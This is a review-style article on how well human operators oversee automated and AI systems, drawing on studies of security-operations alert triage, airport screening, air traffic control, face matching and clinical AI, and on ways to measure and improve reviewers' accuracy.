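Many of the weak explanations repeated the alert's name or copied what the tool displayed. Some analysts confirmed that they had judged the developers' traffic by whether it felt normal. They were right to dismiss the alarm, but a colleague who takes over the case, or a rule writer who wants to stop it from recurring, needs to know that a firewall rule permits the traffic.

Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain well. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own ability wrote several good explanations. The three best performers had worked in IT support, networks and software development, but all three checked several fields in the logs, compared them with the SOC's database of devices, and looked for related events. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes, very confident,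 without having looked at the detailed fields. With 12 people, this is a pattern in the researchers' notes and not a statistical result, but a SOC that lets its most senior or most confident analysts work unchecked should probably reconsider.

Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the device database, and they had not found it in time. That suggests a problem with how the tools present information, although five minutes per case was also short, and most participants said they needed longer.

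The study is also limited to one SOC and six hand-picked cases, and the analysts worked alone, though in practice they can ask a colleague. Some may have known the cause but described it badly. The researchers judged which explanations were good enough, and their initial judgements agreed 82 per cent of the time. Moosmann and colleagues count the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but they say in a footnote that it was a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score drops to 75 per cent.

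An earlier study by Kersten and colleagues, which Moosmann and colleagues discuss, had a similar result. Four analysts each judged ten alerts and were right in 36 of 40 verdicts, taking a median of ten minutes per alert while thinking aloud. Analysts were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time across the two studies, but this doesn't establish a general rate, because both studies were small and real attacks were much more common in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise than in an ordinary alert queue.

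### People miss more when threats are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first experiments on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1 per cent.

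Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for the effect in cyber security. Participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails with sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the messages. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. On such a curve, each halving of the rate lowers accuracy by about the same amount, whether from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1.

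The sample was only 33 people, all students, according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. At the 1 per cent rate, each participant saw only three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, the result for rare attacks depends on about 33 attack emails. Wider research on visual search makes the direction of the effect believable, but the exact curve needs a larger test.

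When automation stops most attacks, the remaining ones are rarer, and the person at the end becomes more likely to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this the prevalence paradox. Automation can still reduce the number of successful attacks. For example, if 200 of 1,000 emails are attacks and the reader misses 10 per cent of them, 20 succeed. A filter that lets through only ten attacks might push the reader's miss rate up to 30 per cent, but then only three succeed. Estimates of how safe the new arrangement is should therefore not assume the reader's old miss rate.

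The relevant prevalence is the proportion of cases shown to the operator that are attacks. A filter lowers this proportion if it removes attacks and raises it if it removes harmless events. A higher proportion should make the operator's job easier.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people require stronger evidence before reporting a target when they seldom see one. Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis concerns such shifts. Another is that attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after having 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of displays. The cause matters in practice because an analyst whose mind wanders may need a break, while one whose standard of evidence has shifted may need to see more real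 attacks.

### What frequent false alarms do to triage

Every alert in a queue is either real or false, so the rarer real threats are, the larger the share of false alarms. Layman and Roden (2023) varied this share in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly through computing classes and mailing lists, and asked them to act as junior analysts. Each saw 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. A playbook helped them recognise innocent causes such as a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be in another country.

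Two groups each judged 50 alarms, of which 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other. Participants didn't know how many were false or learn whether their answers were right. The table gives the median results for the 51 participants whose data Layman and Roden used.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
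| Share of all decisions that were right | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The fall from 80 to 33 per cent is mostly due to the difference in base rates, not to worse judgement. The group averages imply that participants in the first group escalated about 78 per cent of real alarms and 28 per cent of false ones. Someone who escalated the second group's alarms at those rates would pass on about five real ones and 12 false ones, so only 31 per cent of the escalated alarms would be real. The second group did no worse than that. Layman and Roden conclude that a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent would yield significant improvements in analysts' accuracy. It would certainly mean that a larger share of the cases escalated to senior analysts were real, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes anyone better at judging a single alarm.

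The slowdown is harder to explain away. Participants with more false alarms took about 40 per cent longer, or 21 seconds per alarm instead of 16. They may have checked an unreliable system more carefully. They may also have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looks like, and an earlier experiment supports this second explanation. As Layman and Roden describe it, Dutt and colleagues trained people on alarms of which either 52 or 12 per cent were real, then gave everyone a set in which 32 per cent were. Those who had trained with more attacks detected more of the real ones and raised fewer false alarms. If they had only changed how much evidence they required, one of these figures would have improved at the expense of the other, so they seem to have learned to recognise attacks better.

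Layman and Roden found no significant difference in the share of real alarms that participants escalated, but this is only weak reassurance. Each person in the second group saw just seven real alarms, so one decision moved their score by 14 percentage points, and the group's mean was lower (69 per cent against 78). The task also took less than an hour, so it can't show how a professional would respond after six months of false alarms.

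### Airport screeners who ignore correct alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false alarms. Some of the best measurements of it come from airports, where explosives detectors put a red frame around anything that might be explosive in the X-ray image of a cabin bag. In most countries that use these detectors, staff search every flagged bag, but in some, a screener first decides from the image whether the alarm is real.

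In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 screeners who made this decision with simulated detectors. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre behind the study, gives the results for three versions of the detector.

| Detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that are real | Alarms that screeners accepted |
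| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Adjusted to raise fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns are very close, which CASRA links to the cry-wolf effect. The match alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect screener who accepted every real alarm and dismissed every false one would produce it too. The alarms that screeners dismissed are better evidence. With the first detector, they ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, which lack the wires, battery and detonator that make a bomb recognisable. An automatic rule would have sent 86 of every 100 bags with bare explosives to a search, but the screeners acted on only about 43 of those 86 alarms.

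Screeners did much better with complete bombs, finding 79 to 88 per cent of them depending on the detector. They also accepted correct alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones, so they weren't ignoring alarms at random. Distrust may therefore be only part of the explanation. Bare explosives often look like any harmless organic mass, and a screener who looks inside the red frame and sees nothing suspicious will probably dismiss the alarm. Screeners correctly clear false alarms in the same way, but the detector is most useful for objects that a person can't recognise.

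Judging alarms is harder at a real checkpoint because a smaller share of them would be correct. Real and simulated explosives together appear in 1 to 2 per cent of X-ray images, according to CASRA, so only 4 to 8 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 30 per cent in the experiment. CASRA expects newer scanners to flag fewer than 5 per cent of harmless bags. Even at 5 per cent, if the detector still flagged 86 per cent of explosives, only 15 to 26 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

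A false alarm can also lead a screener to overlook something else in the same bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed the results of 99 professional screeners who each inspected 534 images for bombs, guns and knives. The simulated detector was designed to flag only explosives, and every screener received the same number of false alarms. For some screeners, all of these were on harmless bags. For others, some or all were on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The screeners who received these misplaced alarms had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower, but there was little effect on guns, which are easier to see. They recognised many of the misplaced alarms as wrong and still missed the knife. A plausible reason is that they stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm.

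SOC analysts may be at similar risk. An alert that points to the wrong file on an infected server could lead an analyst to clear the file and close the case, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Air traffic controllers who did not

Air traffic control is a useful test of whether frequent false alarms always produce a cry-wolf effect, because many of its conflict alerts are false. These alerts warn controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar and alert data around 495 alerts in live traffic. Overall, 45 per cent were false, and the rate ranged from 28 to 58 per cent.

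Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these included true alerts, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports similar results for 497 alerts at five facilities, and adds that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases in which aircraft came too close. The two papers have nearly the same authors and sample size, so the second probably doesn't independently confirm the first.

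An unanswered alert is therefore poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because a controller who has already turned the aircraft has no reason to respond. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covers several kinds of alert, also found that controllers did not respond to most of them and that many were very brief.

The results for controllers most likely differ from the airport results because controllers have their own source of information. They follow the aircraft on radar and usually know about a conflict before the software flags it, so they don't have to decide how far to trust the alert. A screener looking at a bare explosive has only the red frame as evidence. This explanation fits the finding that controllers complied less with alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise. In those cases they also relied more on the system, which in this field means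 taking the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change. That conclusion is reasonable when about half of alerts are false, but it would be rash to extend it to a SOC where 99 in 100 are false, or even to all air traffic control. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts who reviewed 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace classified 313 as false. The study by Wickens and colleagues was also observational, so if centres with more false alerts happened to have more experienced controllers, that could have hidden a cry-wolf effect.

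### Operators who follow a wrong answer

Researchers have often tested for the opposite mistake, automation bias, with face matching, because they know whether each pair of faces shows the same person. Border guards do this task when they compare a traveller with a passport photo.

In an early experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, participants decided whether two photos showed the same person while an on-screen label gave the verdict of a made-up algorithm. The label was right in 60 per cent of trials, wrong in 20 per cent and "unresolved" in the rest. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* recounts that people were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it. Telling operators to "use your own judgement" may therefore do little once they have seen the system's answer. The same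 paper found that people rely on the algorithm more when they have less time.

The same bias occurs when the earlier verdict comes from a person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw an earlier verdict attributed to a computer, some saw one attributed to a person, and others saw none. The verdict influenced ratings equally whether it was attributed to a computer or a person. A Tier 2 analyst who reads "Tier 1: looks benign" before opening the logs may be just as exposed as one who reads an AI's summary. The effect seems stronger in harder cases. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a replication by Barragan and colleagues in which the bias was larger when the faces were masked.

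The operator's judgment matters more in police searches of face databases because the operator picks from a list of possible matches. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which participants compared an unknown offender with three candidates, each with a similarity score that the researchers had assigned at random. Participants judged the candidates with higher scores to look more like the offender. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74 per cent of participants picked one of them. That figure doesn't measure automation bias, because some people would have picked an innocent candidate without any scores. In a second task, which replaced the scores with random information about the candidates' past crimes, 57 per cent picked a candidate.

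Complacency is a related problem, in which an operator checks a system less than necessary because it usually works. Huegli and colleagues found no sign of it in their airport experiment and suggested that operators had to keep checking because only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct. By the same reasoning, complacency should be worst with very reliable systems. The low-prevalence effect suggests a similar pattern, because an accurate system's errors are rare targets for its reviewer. The break-even table held c at 60 per cent in every row, but in practice c may well fall as the system improves, which would make the limit on w even stricter.

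### Whether the pair beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. This matters because organisations usually pair a reviewer with an AI system in the hope of better decisions than either would make alone.

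The results varied around the average in ways that matter for security. The pairs showed losses in decision-making tasks and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. They also gained when the person alone was better than the AI, and lost when the AI alone was better. This is likely under the break-even condition, because a stronger system leaves the person fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

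Triage is a decision task, so the result is discouraging for a SOC with a good detector. The same analysis found that people generally did better with AI than without it, so the result doesn't mean that operators should work without AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, cover many tasks far from security, and often used participants with no special training. Gaube and colleagues still cite the meta-analysis as part of their evidence that overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs or to intervene effectively, and they warn that oversight can itself introduce errors and biases.

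Face matching is a closer comparison. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports two experiments in which people who trusted automation more gained more from an algorithm's help. At every level of trust, though, the average participant did worse with the algorithm than the algorithm did alone. A relatively skilled subgroup did better than the algorithm, but an airport can't assume that every border guard is that skilled.

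*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people, including professionals, commonly get 10 to 20 per cent of face matches wrong even in ideal conditions. Suppose a guard who errs 15 per cent of the time reviews an algorithm that errs 5 per cent of the time, and ignores its answers. The guard corrects 85 per cent of the algorithm's mistakes but also changes 15 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, so the overall error rate triples to 15 per cent. At that rate of correction, review reduces errors only if the guard spoils less than about 4.5 per cent of the right answers. To improve on the algorithm, the guard has to accept nearly all its answers and overrule it only with unusually good reason.

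People find that kind of selective deference difficult. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which operators learned that an alarm system was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and then followed it at about the same rate. This habit, called probability matching, adds errors when the system is reliable. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the operator cannot tell which answers are wrong, accepting every answer gives a 5 per cent error rate, while accepting a random 95 per cent and overturning the rest gives 9.5 per cent. In general, if the AI's error rate is e, probability matching gives an error rate of 2e(1 − e), which is nearly double e for any highly reliable system. Because c and w both equal e under probability matching, the break-even condition fails whenever the system is right more than half the time.

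Operators can judge alerts better when they have evidence that the system lacks or has misread. Controllers had the radar picture, and analysts at the university SOC knew that students often set up private tunnels. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions about alarms more than general expertise did.

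## Improving and testing operators' judgement

If a remedy only makes operators overrule an AI system more often, they will correct more of its mistakes but also reject more of its right answers. A better remedy helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Psychologists often measure performance on such tasks with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

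d′ = z(c) − z(w)

As in the break-even condition, c is the share of wrong outputs that the operator corrects and w is the share of right outputs they overturn. The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. An operator who overrules outputs at random has a d′ of 0, whether they overrule 5 per cent or 50 per cent of them.

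### Explanations and confidence displays

An on-screen explanation should let the operator check the reasoning behind an output. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All saw photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Some also saw written explanations, the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, or both. The table compares the plainest display with the fullest. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

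| | Verdict only | Verdict, separate verdicts and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice overruled (c) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right advice overruled (w) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| All advice accepted | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The fuller display mainly led people to agree with the AI more often. This raised their scores because the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, but anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75 per cent.

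Explanations alone raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent but did not significantly change how often people overruled wrong advice. Showing the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. People took matching verdicts from the photographs and the specifications as a sign that the AI was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether or not the verdicts matched. A SOC screen that displays "both detectors agree" could have the same effect if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

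Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. For the 02:40 login, an analyst can check "no travel booked" in seconds if it comes with a link to the travel record, but would have to redo the whole investigation to check a paragraph about "anomalous behaviour".

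*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* reports the test closest to SOC work. In it, 12 analysts and 12 graduate students triaged simulated alerts with four displays.

| Display | Right decisions | Time per alert | Workload rating (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
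| Counterfactual ("what would change the verdict") | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with a rationale on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically, which fits the pattern in the car experiment. The study doesn't report separate results for right and wrong AI recommendations, so the better displays may only have made people more likely to agree with an AI that was usually right. It also didn't test a display without an explanation, and each person judged only four alerts per display. The author works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

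Medical studies report more encouraging results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, found 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four reported no change. But in one of the review's leading examples, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included explanations, and the AI's answers alone could account for the whole gain. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

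Confidence displays should show operators which outputs to check. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing a calibrated probability of attack, a label for uncertainty, and a recommendation that reflects how serious each kind of error is. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is 9.1 per cent. On recorded network data, this design greatly reduced the weighted total of errors. However, the test used fixed rules in place of analysts. One rule escalated alerts above 70 per cent and the other escalated those above 9.1 per cent, so the second was bound to miss fewer attacks, whatever the screen showed. The design also has a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, but it covers probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent, which the 9.1 per cent threshold already escalates.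 The display may well help analysts, but only a test with them can establish that.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes operators think before they can accept an AI's output. The screen might hide the output until the operator has entered their own judgement, or make them wait briefly. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such designs with two simple kinds of explanation, and found that forcing significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also reduced reliance on right advice, so at least part of the effect was general scepticism.

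*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger trial that varied the quality of the advice. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, six with good AI advice and six with misleading advice. One group recorded its own answer before seeing the advice, another saw the advice immediately, and a third worked without AI. With misleading advice, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that answered first as in the group that saw the advice immediately. With good advice they were 0.82 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

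Half the advice in that trial was bad, but a usable security system should be wrong much less often. Suppose that people who see the advice straight away get 40 per cent of cases right when it is misleading and 80 per cent when it is good. If the two odds ratios apply, making their own judgement first would raise the 40 per cent to 56 and lower the 80 per cent to about 77. On these figures, judging first would improve overall results only if the AI is wrong more than about 17 per cent of the time. The loss on good advice may not be real, but if it is, even a small loss can outweigh the gain on misleading advice when nearly all the advice is good.

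*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in a legal setting in which people's verdicts were more accurate before they received wrong AI support than after. This shows that wrong support makes verdicts less accurate, but not that people who have already committed to a verdict will resist the support when they see it. A SOC that asks analysts for a verdict before showing them AI support should therefore keep that first verdict on file as well as the final one. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

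### The heart-sound study

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, examined what physicians do when an AI fails during use. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent.

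One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. In the last block, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

When the AI was 90 per cent reliable, the physicians scored 81 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the last block the AI was always wrong. Physicians could only be right by overruling it, so they must have done so in more than half of these cases. Yet only 12.5 per cent of them (six people) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly. It seems that people can repeatedly reject a system's answers without concluding that the system is faulty.

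In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so some of the fall in accuracy may be due to confusing evidence rather than bad advice. The mismatch may also explain why judging first helped the trainee teachers but not the physicians. The classroom scenarios contained enough evidence for a sound first judgement, whereas a physician who judged first from conflicting cues could easily have committed to the wrong answer.

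The percentages shouldn't be applied to security work. The study was a laboratory test of a single skill, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. A Tier 2 analyst can search the logs or ask a colleague, and may have an hour, but someone who reviews images from a school's gun detector is in much the same position as the physicians, with one picture and a few seconds.

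The poor reporting is more likely to carry over to security operators, because they also see one case at a time and often never learn the right answer. Neely reports that the paper favours monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. Even a small sample can be enough to detect a large rise in the error rate. If a system normally errs in 10 per cent of cases, a SOC that independently checks 50 cases a week should find about five errors. Ten or more would turn up by chance in roughly one week in 40, but nearly every week if the error rate had risen to 40 per cent.

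### A fixed order of investigation

Structured investigation steps are meant to stop analysts from deciding on the first clue they find. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *'Give Me Structure'*, developed such a process with three senior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven. It has 13 checks in four stages:

1. Is the alert relevant? The analyst checks how specific the detection rule is, how old it is, and whether the SOC is responsible for that part of the network.
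2. What other alerts are there? The analyst looks at how often this alert has fired before and what else fired around the same time.
3. What was happening on the network? This stage covers the related logs, the traffic itself, and what the targeted machine is and how it behaved afterwards.
4. Is there evidence of an attack? The analyst identifies the attack and the attacker, looks for signs of success and considers what it would mean for the customer.

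Analysts who follow the process still decide the verdict themselves. Ten junior analysts, all interns, each judged 80 alerts. Five of the analysts used the process and five did not. The researchers graded the answers on 50 of the alerts.

| | Without the process | With the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real threats escalated | 29 of 44 (66%) | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Harmless alerts closed | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
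| All marked decisions that were right | 82% | 92% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Here, closing an alert counts as overruling the detector. The process seems to have helped people tell the cases apart, unlike the fuller display in the car experiment. Everyone who used it was right 90 or 95 per cent of the time, while the others were right 70 to 90 per cent, so the weakest analysts probably gained most.

The analysts' notes suggest how the process worked. One analyst without it dismissed a real connection to an attacker's server because the connection contained only ten packets, and the analyst assumed that anything "below 50" was harmless. That limit came from a different kind of attack. Others without the process dismissed a real threat because alerts of that type had always been false. An analyst with the process held the same belief about those alerts, but found a related alert from the same address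 in the second stage and escalated the case.

The experiment was small and not randomised. The first intake of five interns used the process and the second did not, but the first also had extra training and filled in a worksheet for every alert. All the planted attacks involved malware. Kersten and colleagues did not measure time, and 13 checks per alert could slow a busy shift considerably.

The table also leaves out the number of escalations. Over all 400 decisions in each group, analysts with the process escalated 67 alerts and the others escalated 47. Ten of the 20 extra escalations were real threats. The other ten were among the unmarked alerts, which came from ordinary traffic with no planted attack, so they were probably false alarms. Finding ten more real threats is well worth ten more false alarms, but that ratio depends on how common attacks are, and 22 of the 200 alerts in the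 exercise came from attacks. If one alert in 1,000 were real, the same rates would produce about 120 extra false escalations for each extra threat found. That might still be worthwhile, but Tier 2 would need enough staff to handle them.

### Training, variety and breaks

Training on known failures gives operators particular mistakes to look for. For instance, a trainer could replay the 02:40 case with the file-server logs missing, let the detector score it as harmless, and ask what the analyst could have noticed. General lessons about AI don't seem to be enough. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even after AI literacy training. The review also notes that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases, and that training aimed only at biases has had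 inconsistent results. The analyst who misapplied the 50-packet limit needed to know where the limit came from, and a lecture on automation bias would probably not have helped.

Oversight can also fail because the job is dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had marked 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, which they later judged inefficient, and some felt bored, frustrated or useless. They were happier when they looked for cases where their judgement mattered, such as students who might fail because of an AI error.

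The participants then designed their own screens. They grouped and sorted the answers so they could choose what to check, and added progress bars and a place to share odd answers with colleagues. Two groups removed the button for accepting each answer because it led them back to grading. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with a psychological model of good work to produce 12 design considerations, including variety, feedback and autonomy. In a SOC, variety could mean alternating triage with threat hunting or improving rules. Feedback could mean telling Tier 1 analysts what happened to the cases they escalated, and autonomy could mean letting reviewers choose some of the closed cases they re-examine.

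Nobody has tested whether these screens help people catch more errors, and the task involved no emergencies. Starting with the cases in which the AI is least confident could mean that reviewers never reach the mistakes it made with high confidence. Removing the accept button would suit someone who reviews finished work, but not an analyst who must approve an action before the system can take it.

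Rotation and breaks are meant to limit the time anyone spends passively monitoring. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to doing this for long periods, and Dewis and colleagues found that mind wandering causes most misses of rare targets, which is consistent with this. Neither paper establishes how long a stint should be. A SOC could find out by comparing the share of planted attacks that analysts catch early in a stint with the share they catch late in one.

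### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

The only figure managers have about oversight is often the share of the system's outputs that operators accept. Suppose four reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Agreement with the system | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
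| Overturns exactly the wrong outputs | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overturns 50 outputs at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| Overturns 50 right outputs | 95% | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Operators who agree with a system 95 per cent of the time could be correcting all of its errors or doubling the number of errors. Changes in the agreement rate are no easier to interpret. In the car experiment, agreement rose from 65 per cent with the plainest display to 74 per cent with the fullest, while the share of wrong advice that people caught fell from 44 to 35 per cent.

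A SOC therefore needs to score c and w separately, and should compare how the operator and system perform together with how each performs alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians scored 74 per cent on diagnostic reasoning without the language model GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A hospital that measured only the assisted physicians would not have known how much of the model's ability they were failing to use. In an interview published by Michigan Law, the case for monitoring is also about how well the human and AI perform together over time.

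### Planted cases and blind reviews

Calculating c and w requires knowing the right answers. Airports create cases with known answers by projecting fictional threat images into X-ray scans of real bags. The machine records whether the screener reacts and then reveals that the threat was fictional.

Kersten and colleagues did something similar with network attacks. They took recordings of real malware traffic, changed the internal addresses to unused ones on the monitored network, and fed the traffic through the SOC's sensor to raise ordinary alerts. The analysts worked in a near-identical copy of their usual environment, separate from live operations. A SOC that plants test cases in its live queue needs someone on duty who knows which ones they are and can stop an analyst from shutting down a real server in response to one.

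If an AI drafts verdicts for operators to review, the test cases planted among their work must include wrong drafts, such as a real attack labelled benign. Neely recommends planting known errors and recording what share reviewers find, and also setting fixed limits beyond which the machine must hand the decision to a person. The test must also include correct drafts that look equally doubtful, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. Otherwise, a reviewer who has learned to distrust anything odd would get a perfect score.

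Small tests measure analysts' accuracy only roughly. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has scored 80 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 per cent. Scoring a team over several months therefore makes more sense than ranking individuals every week. Planted cases also make threats less rare, so analysts may be more alert during a test than usual. Nor can these tests show how analysts would handle a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant.

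In a blind second review, a second analyst judges a random sample of real, closed alerts without seeing the AI's output or the first analyst's verdict, either of which could influence the answer. The overlap between the two analysts' findings can be used to estimate how many threats both missed. Suppose one analyst finds 40 real threats in the sample, the other finds 35, and 30 of these are the same. If they make their mistakes independently, the sample contains about 40 × 35 / 30 ≈ 47 threats. They found 45 between them, so both missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because colleagues tend to share blind spots, as the Eindhoven analysts did about alerts that had always been false.

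Some misses are discovered only later. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. The researchers counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, and concluded that AI-supported reading was no worse. A SOC can check for misses in a similar way whenever it discovers an intrusion, by finding every earlier alert the intruder triggered and recording who closed it and what the AI had recommended.

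### Practice without the system

Operators who always work with an AI may get worse at working without it. The best recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that after AI became routine, the share of colonoscopies done without AI that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than proof.

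The same review describes a randomised trial in which AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent while doctors were using it. The trial involved different doctors, so the two results can't simply be combined, but both could apply to the same clinic, where patients would be better off on most days but worse off whenever the system was down.

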